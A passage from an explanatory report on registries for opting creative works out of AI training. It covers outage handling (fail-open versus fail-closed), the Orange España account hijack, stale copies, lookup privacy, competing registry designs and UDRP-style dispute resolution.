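Spare servers in other countries didn't help, because the faulty policy reached them as quickly as it reached everything else. A permission registry that copied each change to all its servers at once could fail the same way. It could instead release each change to one server and wait a few minutes before sending it to the rest, though this would briefly delay every genuine opt-out.

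Google and Cloudflare made opposite choices about what to do when a permission check gets no answer. Google promised to redesign Service Control to fail open, which means letting a request through if the check itself breaks. Cloudflare had designed Access to fail closed and refuse anyone it couldn't identify. Both choices are sensible, because a customer who exceeds a usage limit for two hours costs Google a little money, whereas a stranger inside a company's payroll system could do lasting damage.

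### How browsers handle a missing answer

The Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) lets a browser check with a certificate authority, while a page loads, whether the site's certificate has been withdrawn early. If the browser gets no reply, it must either accept the certificate or block the site, a choice browsers have faced for about 20 years.

Most browsers chose to accept a certificate when they couldn't check whether it had been revoked. Feisty Duck's *The Slow Death of OCSP* traces this to the protocol's slow adoption. OCSP became a standard in 1999, but Internet Explorer didn't turn it on by default until 2006 and Firefox until 2008. Certificate authorities had little traffic to serve, so they neglected their servers, which proved slow and unreliable once the queries arrived. In a comment on the Mozilla bug report *Sites serving revoked TLS certificates*, denschub puts the share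 of checks that fail through network errors at about 10%. At that rate, a browser that rejected certificates after failed checks would regularly block legitimate websites.

When a status check fails open, an attacker who can intercept a visitor's connection to use a stolen certificate can usually block the check too, so it fails in the situation it was designed for. text/plain's *Certificate Revocation in Microsoft Edge* (2022) gives this as one reason why Edge followed Chrome in 2018 and stopped making live checks for most certificates. The other reasons were delays of up to tens of seconds, unreliable servers, and privacy.

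A training-data pipeline that fails open accepts works whenever the registry doesn't answer, so a broken connection gives the developer more material and little reason to fix it quickly. A regulator could weaken this incentive by requiring the pipeline to log each work it accepted without an answer and look it up again before training starts.

### A hypothetical year with 8.76 hours of downtime

Suppose a registry works 99.9% of the time, so it is down for 8.76 hours a year. A pipeline makes one million lookups every hour, and 3% of the works it looks up carry a reservation. These numbers are invented, although 3% happens to match The Decoder's estimate for the early opt-outs. The pipeline makes 8.76 million lookups during the year's downtime.

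- If it fails open, it ignores 8,760,000 × 0.03 = 262,800 reservations.
- If it fails closed, it wrongly blocks 8,760,000 × 0.97 = 8,497,200 works that it was free to use.

Failing closed can be the better rule even though it produces about 32 times as many errors. If *a* is the harm from ignoring one reservation and *b* is the harm from wrongly blocking one work, failing closed is better when 0.03*a* is greater than 0.97*b*, which means *a* must be more than about 32 times *b*. The illustrator would probably say that it is, since training on a work is so hard to undo. If half of all works carried reservations, failing closed would be better whenever *a* was greater than *b*.

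A training pipeline can avoid both results by setting the 8.76 million files aside and looking them up when the registry is back online, which takes some storage and less than nine hours. Chatbots and payment agents need an answer immediately, so the choice between failing open and failing closed mostly affects them.

If the registry closes permanently and the pipeline fails open, it ignores 262.8 million reservations in the first year, 1,000 times as many as before. If it fails closed, it collects nothing, which no developer will accept for long, so in practice the pipeline will fail open after a closure. The developer's rule for short outages therefore needs a time limit and an instruction for what happens afterwards, such as falling back to the last good copy of the registry.

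### One password at Orange Spain

The outage at Orange España, Spain's second-largest mobile operator, began with one stolen password. The servers of RIPE NCC, the regional internet registry for Europe, kept working throughout. RIPE NCC runs an online portal where network operators publish signed statements of which networks may announce their addresses. Many other networks reject any route that contradicts such a statement.

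On 3 January 2024, somebody logged in to Orange's account with the password "ripeadmin", which was in a public collection of leaked passwords. Cartwright-Cox (2024), in *Signed but not secure*, notes that the account had no two-factor authentication, so the password was enough. According to APNIC's *Digging into the Orange España Hack* (2024), the intruder made small changes over several hours in the morning. In the afternoon, the intruder published statements that assigned two blocks of Orange's addresses, about two million in total, to an unrelated network.

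Networks that checked the statements began discarding Orange's routes, as the system required, and the number of routes in circulation fell from about 9,200 to 7,400. *Signed but not secure*, a blog post by Cartwright-Cox (benjojo, 2024), estimates that most of the company's more than nine million customers lost access to many websites for three to four hours. According to The Record, Orange said that no customer data had been compromised.

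Orange's account had apparently never published a statement before that day. Networks usually accept a route that no statement covers, so most of Orange's addresses had been reachable until a false statement made them unreachable. Similarly, if AI systems treat a work with no registry entry as permitted, a single false entry can stop them from using it.

RIPE NCC (2024) then looked for other exposed accounts and found 870 with leaked passwords. Its routine monitoring had detected only about half of them. It linked 104 of the 870 to members that manage address blocks. Two-factor authentication had been optional, and RIPE NCC has since made it compulsory and tightened its password rules. Orange finished correcting its own records on 8 January, five days after it restored service.

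A single account at a permission registry may control the permissions for millions of works. An intruder in an account like Shutterstock's at the Do Not Train Registry could have withdrawn the opt-out for 400 million files by deleting one line. Two-factor authentication is the obvious protection. The operator could also hold any change that affects more than, say, 10,000 works until a second person at the claimant confirms it through a separate channel.

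Systems that rely on a registry can also decline to act on suspicious changes. Amazon's network kept sending traffic to Orange throughout the outage, although Amazon normally rejects routes that contradict the signed statements. Someone familiar with the system told Cartwright-Cox that it makes an exception when rejecting a route would move a very large amount of traffic. Cartwright-Cox doesn't recommend copying this, because an exception that almost never operates is hard to test and might one day let a real hijack through. The idea is less risky for a training pipeline. If 400 million works change from "forbidden" to "allowed" overnight, the pipeline can wait a week before using them and lose very little.

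### Copies and stale consent

The usual protection against outages is to keep a local copy of the registry, though the copy can be out of date. A copy is also a practical necessity at the scale of AI training. EUIPO says developers would need local access to the database of Liccium, a registry project that uses ISCC fingerprints, because live queries aren't viable for so many files.

The Orange outage shows that changes spread unevenly. Cartwright-Cox estimates that the first networks dropped the routes about 20 minutes after the false statements. Others followed in stages, probably because each network refreshes its copy on its own schedule. After Orange corrected the statements, most networks took about an hour to restore the routes.

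It would be excellent for a withdrawal of consent to take effect within an hour. If copies of the registry update from other copies, the longest possible delay is the sum of their refresh intervals. The intervals in this comparison are invented.

| How the pipeline gets an answer | Longest delay before a withdrawal takes effect | What the operator learns |
|---|---|---|
| Live lookup | Seconds, if the registry is up | Every work checked, and when |
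| Live lookup, with answers kept for 24 hours | 24 hours | Each work checked, at most once a day |
| Weekly download from a mirror that updates daily | 8 days | Nothing about individual works |
| Signed answer that travels with the file and expires after 7 days | 7 days | Which files need answers, but not who reads them |

The last arrangement already exists for web certificates. The website fetches a signed, dated reply from its certificate authority and hands it to each visitor, which is called stapling. A certificate can also be set to make browsers require it. The idea never became popular enough to survive everywhere. *Ending OCSP Support in 2025* (Aas, 2024) set out how Let's Encrypt, a large non-profit authority, would stop issuing certificates with that requirement and phase out its live status answers altogether. The fan who reposts the lighthouse drawing also controls the page,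 so they would have no reason to include the illustrator's latest reply.

A signature on an offline copy doesn't prove that the copy is current, so a developer could keep using a convenient old version unless each copy had an expiry date. The pipeline then needs a rule for expired copies, such as continuing to obey a "forbidden" entry but no longer relying on an "allowed" one.

These delays can all be short compared with the time a dataset spends in storage. Stability AI's deadline for opt-outs from Stable Diffusion 3 was 3 March 2023, and it announced the model almost a year later. An artist who decided to opt out in April 2023 was too late, even if the registry recorded her choice. The documentation for datadiligence, Spawning's software for developers, notes that consent can change after a static dataset is created. Checking every work against the registry again on the day training begins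 would help more than refreshing a cache every hour during collection.

In September 2025, Common Crawl, whose free web archive is a common source of training data, published the full list of legal opt-out requests it had received, partly because many people who use its data didn't know about them (Common Crawl, 2025). Publishing the full list is the simplest way to let others copy it, and anyone who saved a copy could keep it even if Common Crawl disappeared. But copies can go out of date. Common Crawl has since marked the announcement as obsolete, and somebody who saved the list in 2025 may not know where to find a newer one.

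### What the operator learns from lookups

A live lookup shows the registry's operator what the party making the query is doing. Certificate authorities could have used status checks to record which websites people visited, which is one reason browsers dropped the checks. The operator of a permission registry would see which works each developer was collecting, how many and when, which might reveal a new product months before its launch. With chatbots and image generators, the operator could also learn about individual users. For example, a query to a likeness registry shows that somebody has just asked for a picture of a particular person.

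Sending a fingerprint instead of the file does little to hide which works a developer is checking, because the operator can recognise the fingerprint of any work in its own registry. An operator that also sells licences could raise its price after seeing a developer look up one illustrator's whole portfolio. EUIPO reports that Spawning, which planned to sell licences, was exploring ways for developers to exclude opted-out works without revealing which works they were checking.

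Downloading the whole registry solves the problem for developers but exposes claimants, since anyone can then read who has refused what. CRLite, Firefox's replacement for live status checks, avoids part of this trade-off. The browser checks its own copy, so the authority learns nothing and an outage there doesn't interrupt the check. Mozilla's *CRLite* says that the full lists of withdrawn certificates take up 300 MB, while CRLite encodes the same information in about 300 kB a day. daily.dev's *CRLite*, a summary of that post, adds that updates arrive every 12 hours and that Chrome's hand-picked list covers only about 1% of withdrawn certificates. Firefox began using the system in August 2025, as Mozilla's *Fast, private and secure (pick three)* (2025) announced.

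A permission registry could use the same idea, but with less benefit. CRLite can be both compact and exact because transparency logs list nearly all the certificates it has to classify. Pictures have no such list, so a compact file would sometimes return "forbidden" for a work that nobody had registered. A Bloom filter, a standard data structure, would need about 360 MB to cover 100 million exact codes and keep that error to one in a million. This is a manageable download, but the filter recognises only exact matches, so it would miss a cropped copy of the lighthouse.

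### Orders and pressure

An operator that everyone depends on is also a convenient target for a lawsuit or a government. In 2021 AFRINIC, the regional internet registry for Africa, tried to take back IP addresses from a company that held millions of them. The company sued, and a court in Mauritius froze AFRINIC's bank accounts for several months. As the litigation continued, a court put the registry under a receiver in 2023, and its members did not elect a new board until September 2025. AFRINIC's database kept working, but thousands of networks that had no part in the dispute depended on an organisation that at one point couldn't freely pay its staff.

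Political requests can target a whole country. Days after Russia's invasion in 2022, Ukraine asked ICANN to revoke Russia's domain endings. ICANN refused, saying its role was to keep the internet working. It could refuse partly because Ukraine had no legal power over it. An opt-out registry run from Brussels or Washington would be subject to the courts and sanctions there, and might have to stop serving claimants from a particular country even if its staff disagreed.

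Operators can also deny AI systems access to the registry. Spawning's developer software needed a key from Spawning for bulk checks, so the company could in principle have cut off one developer while still serving that developer's competitors. The developer would then have had to either use the material without checking for opt-outs or not use it at all.

Keeping copies of the registry in several countries makes an order to delete an entry less effective, because a mirror abroad can keep publishing it. But this also weakens orders that correct false entries. If a fan registers an illustrator's drawing as his own and a court orders the operator to cancel the entry, pipelines that use the mirror may still receive a record listing the drawing as the fan's.

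## Central, federated or no registry: the competing designs

How quickly anyone can correct a false entry depends partly on how many bodies hold a copy of it, and the people designing registries for Europe disagree about how many should. Some want one official register. Others want federated registries, which are separate but share a protocol so that one query can search them all. Much of the technology industry would rather have no registry and improve the signals that websites already publish.

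The camps overlap. Paul Keller of Open Future co-wrote both the main proposal for federated registries and the IETF draft that defines a vocabulary for website signals.

### One official register

One argument for a single register is that developers have to find opt-outs and can't search everywhere. McCarthy (2026) reports in *Reflecting on the CommonsDB Final Conference* that a study for the EU Intellectual Property Office (EUIPO) identified hundreds of rights databases across Europe. A single register would also expose conflicts, because an illustrator and a fan who both claimed the same drawing would have to do so in the same place. Finally, a public body has no licences to sell and is likely to outlast a start-up, an assumption that looks fairly strong after the apparent closure of Spawning's registry.

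Creative Commons comes close to this position by asking for a standard and an EU registry of opt-outs, though its October submission doesn't specify whether one database should hold them. It has an interest in clear permissions because people use its licences to grant them. It also wants a broader right to mine works for research, including public-interest AI, which would limit what an opt-out could block.

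An official in a central office has no better evidence than Spawning had of who drew the lighthouse, and an official label could make the fan's false entry more convincing. Supporters can reply that a single operator applies one standard of proof, whereas a developer that consults ten registries depends on the one with the weakest standard. They can also point out that local copies would keep lookups working during an outage. Those are good answers about security, but they don't help the official decide between the illustrator's claim and the fan's.

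Even the public bodies that might run a central register want to limit its role. At the CommonsDB conference in September 2026, a European Commission official presented a design from the Commission's study that combines a central search layer with separate enrolment bodies. McCarthy reports that the Commission plans a pilot with EUIPO, which would run the central layer.

EUIPO's own proposal, CopyrightView, would connect existing databases and leave their owners in control of the data. Wolters Kluwer's *The EUIPO’s Metadata Mapping Study* reports broad support for it, provided it does not duplicate what already exists. EUIPO has an interest here too, since both plans would enlarge its role.

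### Many registries joined by a protocol

Keller and Posth start from the premise that the organisations closest to the works are best placed to check claims, correct errors and answer for their records. They conclude that Europe will need many registries, because a film archive and a music society know different things. A common protocol would let developers search them all at once. A public body would set the standards, certify the registries that meet them and run a layer that combines their records. They propose EUIPO for this role, since it already operates the EU's two copyright databases.

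The premise about closeness is convincing for a museum's paintings, or for songs on which a society already pays royalties, but much weaker for an illustrator who sells drawings online and belongs to no organisation. Some registry would have to accept her based on documents she supplies herself, and the fan could apply to the same registry.

A dishonest claimant could also choose the certified registry with the weakest checks. The claimant's entry would then appear in the same search results as a museum's. Certification would help, but eMudhra's weak keys persisted through two independent audits.

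The best reply is that a federated answer can show which registry admitted each entry. A developer could then give less weight to a lax registry, and the certifying body could suspend it or restrict it to its own sector. This works only if the combined layer shows which registry each entry came from. Keller and Posth want that layer to provide "one authoritative view" of all the registries. If two registries disagreed about the lighthouse, EUIPO would have to show both claims or pick one, and picking one would make it the central judge that federation was meant to avoid.

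This proposal relies on the CommonsDB pilot, which Open Future led with Commission funding. Open Future's partner Liccium builds registry technology and could gain business if Europe adopted the design. Liccium's Sebastian Posth co-wrote the proposal and a chapter of the pilot's first report, *CommonsDB feasibility study Part 1* (Keller, McCarthy and colleagues, 2025). The people who judged the pilot a success had also built it, which is common for pilots, but an outside evaluation would still be useful.

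### The CommonsDB pilot

CommonsDB is a registry of public-domain and openly licensed works. It's the largest known public registry built on ISCC fingerprints, with more than 6.6 million declarations by October 2026.

An institution that supplies data computes each file's fingerprint on its own computers and declares the work's status. It signs the declaration with a qualified certificate, and a digital credential links the signature to the institution.

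The registry keeps these short records separate from the full descriptions of the works, which makes the records easy to copy. Posth demonstrated a complete copy of 6.5 million records running on ordinary hardware such as a Mac mini. Such a copy avoids the outages and loss of privacy that come with live lookups. The copies also synchronise continuously, so a correction should arrive much sooner than through a weekly download.

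In January 2026 McCarthy and Keller reported that the pilot had just over 250,000 declarations, from the Europeana Foundation and Wikimedia Sverige. By September it had about 26 times as many, from five suppliers. The three new suppliers were the Rijksmuseum in Amsterdam, the National Gallery of Denmark and the Netherlands Institute for Sound and Vision.

This is good evidence that a registry can sign, store and distribute millions of records cheaply. But "verified" refers to the institution's identity, not to what it declares. For example, a museum that has the wrong year of death for a photographer might declare his pictures free to use 12 years too early.

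### What happens when anyone can register

All five suppliers are heritage institutions or non-profit organisations. They declared that people could use works freely, so none of them could collect a licence fee by lying. An opt-out registry would have to admit people who want to block works or get paid for them, so the pilot provides very little evidence of how often those people would make false declarations.

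YouTube's public web form is a better guide to the rate of false registry entries, since YouTube judged over 6% of requests made through it in 2025 to be likely false claims of ownership. If 6% of 6.6 million registry entries were false, that would be 396,000 entries. The real rate could be much lower, because an opt-out pays nothing directly, or higher, because fewer owners would notice a false opt-out.

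Vetting the suppliers wouldn't solve this if the suppliers accepted entries from customers they hadn't vetted. MediaMuv, for example, got into Content ID through a company that YouTube trusted.

The pilot's method of handling conflicts also depends on whether suppliers are willing to correct their declarations. CommonsDB detects contradictory declarations and refers them to the suppliers to correct. Two museums that disagree about when a painter died can compare their sources, and neither loses much by admitting a mistake. But the fan has no reason to withdraw his claim to the lighthouse drawing, so he would only learn from a referral that the illustrator objects. If she had never registered, the system wouldn't detect a conflict.

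Bitkom warned in January that Liccium's opt-out protocol had no way to resolve competing claims and might centralise inaccurate rights data. CommonsDB's referrals address that criticism where claimants make honest mistakes, but not where they commit fraud. A more demanding pilot would admit individual illustrators and photographers, attach small licence fees to some entries, and publish how many conflicts arose and how long they lasted.

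### Signals at the source

Supporters of having no registry point out that a rule in a site's robots.txt file in practice comes from somebody who controls the site, so no outside operator has to stay solvent or keep intruders out. They also argue that a single international standard would be simpler for publishers and developers than a collection of European protocols.

The IETF set up its AI Preferences group nearly two years ago to write a standard for stating how AI systems may use online content. The group's current draft, *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), defines two uses, AI training and search. A website can allow or disallow each, and if it does neither, the preference is "unknown". The draft leaves the handling of unknown preferences to developers and the law.

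A companion draft, the IETF's *AI Preference Attachment* (2025), puts these preferences on a new line in robots.txt, optionally limited to one part of the site. The illustrator could allow search engines to use her whole portfolio but forbid training on it. The names of uses are case-sensitive, so if she typed one with a capital letter, the software would treat her preference as unknown, and she would lose her opt-out wherever an unknown preference counts as permission.

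Progress has been slow. The group moved its target for submitting the drafts from August 2025 to August 2026, according to the IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)*. In March, the chair told a meeting that the group made progress when it met but little in between, according to the minutes (IETF, 2026). The August version of the vocabulary still had a notice that it did not reflect consensus. Cooper reports that the definitions of training and search are now mostly agreed, while uses such as live retrieval remain contentious.

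The four large companies' announcement in October bypassed some of this. In *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, Kelley proposes keeping the robots.txt format but letting a rule name a purpose, such as training, instead of a crawler. A publisher could then refuse training by every participating company without tracking the names of their crawlers. The proposal has no formal standing at the IETF, and the working group has not adopted it. Cooper thinks it may still become the standard in practice, because all four companies have committed to supporting it by 2027.

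Companies can still interpret or retire the same signal differently. Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, reports that Google will also apply the new rule to grounding, in which Gemini uses retrieved pages to support an answer. Microsoft will stop treating two older page settings, NoArchive and NoCache, as AI opt-outs on 1 March 2027. A publisher who relies on one of those settings and doesn't hear about the change will lose that opt-out without having changed anything on the site. Doing without a registry therefore doesn't remove the risk of abandonment, since a signal is useless once developers stop reading it.

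The main objection is that the illustrator can't control the fan's page. Keller and Thomson accept that a robots.txt preference shows only that it came from the server, which may be passing on somebody else's wishes. The Disruptive Competition Project's criticisms of file metadata don't solve this problem. To keep the fan's copy out of training, the illustrator would still have to get it taken down, along with every other copy she found.

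The Disruptive Competition Project belongs to the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta. Robots.txt is cheap for such companies to obey, and it leaves them free to collect copies from other people's sites that permit it. CCIA also raises a concern unrelated to its members' costs, that attaching identities to files could endanger journalists and dissidents. Human rights groups have opposed the practice for that reason. Bitkom, which also treats robots.txt as the baseline, represents more than 2,300 companies, including almost all the global technology firms.

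Some opponents think even source signals go too far. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, Noble (2026) argues in *The Free and Open Web Is Under Attack at the IETF* that automated crawling supports journalism, research and the preservation of online material. A narrow definition of training reduces the conflict with those uses, but a crawler that serves several purposes may still lose access if a publisher blocks it completely.

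### The case against every opt-out

In *The insurmountable problems with generative AI opt-outs*, Newton-Rex (2024) rejects all of these designs. He is a composer and former Stability AI employee who later founded Fairly Trained, a non-profit that certifies AI companies that license their training data. Its certificates would be more valuable if the law required permission.

He argues that source signals miss copies on other sites, and that fingerprints miss works that have changed form, such as a screenshot of an article or a new recording of a registered song. Most people also never use an opt-out. When the music library AudioSparx let its members opt out of a training deal, 10% did so, but in a survey of songwriters, composers and publishers in Australia and New Zealand, 95% thought developers should have to ask first. He concludes that making creators find and use each opt-out is unfair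 even if the technology works, and that developers should use only works whose owners have opted in.

The figures come from different groups of people, so the gap between them is only suggestive. Some AudioSparx members may have been happy with the deal. But Lawenda's finding that platform defaults greatly affect opt-out rates supports the idea that many owners never make a choice. Newton-Rex's technical criticism is stronger against a promise to catch every copy than against a registry that catches some copies robots.txt would miss.

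Requiring permission would protect the illustrator better when a record is missing or a server fails, because the default would be "forbidden". Developers would still need to know who can give permission. If they could train only on licensed works, a false "allowed" entry would become more valuable, and the fan could try to sell a licence for the lighthouse drawing. Newton-Rex could answer that a contract at least identifies somebody to sue, though suing would help only if the seller has money and lives within a court's jurisdiction.

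### Who settles a conflict

Every design needs a rule for contradictory claims, and a rule that suits one design can fail badly in another. Keller and Thomson propose that the most restrictive preference should apply when there's no other way to resolve a conflict. This is reasonable for website signals because few people can add one to a given site. But anyone can file a claim in an open registry, so a rival could override the illustrator's "allowed" by filing "forbidden".

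| Arrangement | Who decides | When it works badly |
|---|---|---|
| IETF draft's default | Nobody, because the strictest preference applies | Strangers can add preferences |
| CommonsDB | The suppliers who disagree | One of them is lying |
| DMCA counter-notice | A court, if the sender of the takedown notice sues | Neither side can afford a lawsuit |
| Domain-name disputes | An independent panel | The thing in dispute is worth less than the fee |

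The domain-name system is the most useful of these to examine because its panels decide thousands of cases a year out of court. Under the Uniform Domain-Name Dispute-Resolution Policy (UDRP), a trademark owner can try to recover a name from somebody who registered it to exploit the trademark. Registrants of .com and many other domain names agree to the policy in their contracts, so they can't refuse to take part.

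The complainant has to prove that the name is identical or confusingly similar to its trademark, that the holder has no legitimate interest in the name, and that the holder registered and used it in bad faith. These questions are narrow enough that panels can decide most cases from written evidence. A panel can transfer the name, cancel it or reject the complaint, but it can't award damages.

Bustem's *UDRP Procedure Guide* sets out the main steps:

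1. The registrar locks the name so that the holder can't transfer it during the case.
2. The holder has 20 days to respond.
3. The dispute service appoints a panel, and a single panellist has 14 days to decide.
4. The registrar carries out the decision after ten business days unless the losing holder goes to court.

The registrar can also confirm who holds the domain name. In a 2026 case about grinderscape.org, the registrar did so on the day it received the request, according to the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO, 2026). WIPO is a United Nations agency and the largest provider of domain name dispute resolution.

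A UDRP case at WIPO usually takes about 60 days and costs the complainant $1,500 for up to five domain names (Murphy, 2026, *WIPO doubles the speed of UDRP cases*). Since March 2026, complainants have been able to pay $4,000 for a decision in about 30 days. WIPO also charges $4,000 for an ordinary case with three panellists, and none of these fees cover lawyers.

Domain Name Wire's *UDRP cybersquatting decisions fall in 2025* (2026) reports 8,476 decisions across all five providers in 2025, 0.9% fewer than in 2024. WIPO had a record year, but it counts filings rather than decisions and includes disputes under some national policies. GigaLaw's *Domain Names in UDRP Cases Spike 41%* reports that decisions rose by nearly 15% in the first quarter of 2026, and GigaLaw found another 11% rise in the second quarter.

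Complainants nearly always win domain disputes. Panels transferred 2,840 of the 3,015 names covered in GigaLaw's *2025 Q2 Domain Dispute Digest* (2025), or 94%. Most complaints concern obvious abuse, so a high success rate is not by itself evidence of bias. The rate also excludes cases that settle early. GigaLaw's *Domain Name Disputes Rise and Fall in 2025* reports that more than 8% of cases end before a decision.

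### Complaints in bad faith

Some companies use the UDRP to try to take a domain name from its legitimate holder, which panels call reverse domain name hijacking. Panels at the two largest providers made 86 such findings in 2025, up from 56 in 2024 and 47 in 2022, according to Domain Name Wire's *2025 in review reverse domain name hijacking* (2026). That is about 1% of the 8,236 decisions counted for the same providers in Domain Name Wire's *WIPO handles record number of domain disputes in 2025* (2026).

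The increase may partly be because panels considered more often whether a complaint was in bad faith. They did so in more than 200 cases in 2025, compared with 122 in 2024, and a trade group for domain owners had been training panellists to do this. Domain Name Wire also attributes the increase to the rising price of good names, and expects AI tools to encourage more people to file hopeless complaints without a lawyer.

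A company called DrivenData tried to take drivendata.com from a university researcher who had registered it in 2000, nearly 14 years before the company's business began. DomainGang's *DrivenData.com complaint backfires with Reverse Domain Name Hijacking finding* reports that the panel would have made the company pay his legal costs if the rules had allowed it. The researcher kept the name, and the company paid only its own costs. Senders of false DMCA notices often avoid a financial penalty too, though for different legal reasons.

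### Could a registry copy the UDRP?

An opt-out registry could require claimants to agree, when they enrol, to let outside panels review disputes. The panels could decide only narrow questions, such as whether a claimant had any plausible basis for their declaration, and leave difficult contracts and joint authorship to the courts.

Evidence would still be harder to get than in domain name disputes. A trademark owner can usually produce a registration certificate, and the registrar knows who holds the name, but the illustrator has only indirect evidence. Someone who never joined the registry also wouldn't have agreed to its procedure, though the operator could let that person complain.

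The cost is harder to overcome. Over the whole scheme, MediaMuv collected an average of about $468 per song title, less than a third of the basic $1,500 UDRP fee. Even if one complaint could cover five titles for that fee, challenging all 50,000 would take 10,000 complaints and cost $15 million. YouTube users disputed more than 12.8 million Content ID claims in 2025, about 1,500 times the number of UDRP decisions.

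A registry could reserve panels for the few disputes that simpler checks don't resolve. For most disputed entries, it could ask both sides for evidence and cancel the entry if its claimant didn't respond. It might also require a small deposit with each complaint, which the complainant would get back unless a reviewer found that the complaint was made in bad faith. The operator would have to waive the deposit for people who couldn't afford it, and somebody who could open many accounts might still treat lost deposits as a business expense.

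A version of the UDRP's lock would also be useful. The registry could prevent either claimant from transferring or editing an entry while a dispute over it was open. A disputed "forbidden" entry could remain in force for a limited time, but a disputed "allowed" entry would immediately stop authorising new uses. A rival could still interrupt genuine licences by complaining, so repeated complaints about the same work would need new evidence.

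### Weighing an entry as evidence

Until someone resolves a dispute, the pipeline has to act on uncertain information. It can treat an entry as evidence and estimate how likely the entry is to be genuine and how much harm would result from relying on it if it isn't.

Let *p* be the probability that an entry is genuine. As in the earlier outage example, *a* is the harm from using a work against its owner's wishes, and *b* is the harm from wrongly leaving one out. Obeying a "forbidden" entry causes less expected harm than ignoring it when *pa* > (1 − *p*)*b*. For an "allowed" entry, the condition is *pb* > (1 − *p*)*a*. If *a* is ten times *b*, obeying a "forbidden" entry is better when the odds that it is genuine are above 1 to 10, while obeying an "allowed" entry is better only when those odds are above 10 to 1.

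Suppose, as an invented example, that four in five entries from unverified accounts are genuine, which gives odds of 4 to 1. Each piece of evidence multiplies those odds by how much more often it accompanies genuine entries than false ones. Suppose also that confirmation from an artist's long-established account is ten times as common for genuine entries as for false ones, while an open dispute is 20 times as common for false entries and recent bulk filing is ten times as common for them.

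| Evidence about the entry | Odds that it is genuine | Obey "forbidden"? | Obey "allowed"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified account, no dispute | 4 to 1 | Yes | No |
| Confirmation from the artist's established account | 40 to 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Unverified account, open dispute | 1 to 5 | Yes | No |
| Unverified account, open dispute, recent bulk filing | 1 to 50 | No | No |

The multiplication is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent. An intruder who takes over the illustrator's email may also control her website and social media account, so all three confirmations could come from one theft. Entries that several registries copied from the same source should also count as one piece of evidence.

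An entry's age is harder to interpret. If a drawing has been listed as "forbidden" in a searchable registry for three years, its true owner has had time to object, which makes the entry somewhat more credible, though if the drawing is obscure, perhaps nobody was looking. Age can also make an "allowed" entry less reliable, because the illustrator may have changed her mind or sold her rights. A pipeline should therefore ask for confirmation before relying on an old permission.

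The harm varies too. Leaving out one picture of a lighthouse does the developer very little harm, but obeying a bulk claim over two million public-domain engravings could remove most of a subject from a dataset. The pipeline should therefore require better proof for the bulk claim, even if each individual entry looks equally plausible. The balance is different for agents consulting a registry of tools. If trusting a bad payment tool would do 1,000 times as much harm as passing over a good one, the agent needs odds better than 1,000 to 1 that the tool is good, and proof that somebody controlled a GitHub account falls far short of that.

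Developers have a reason to choose weights that let them ignore inconvenient opt-outs. A regulator could require them to publish the weights and keep a record of each entry they rejected. In Europe a genuine reservation may be binding even if the developer put the odds that it was genuine at 1 to 50, so it would be safer to have a person check such a work before training on it.
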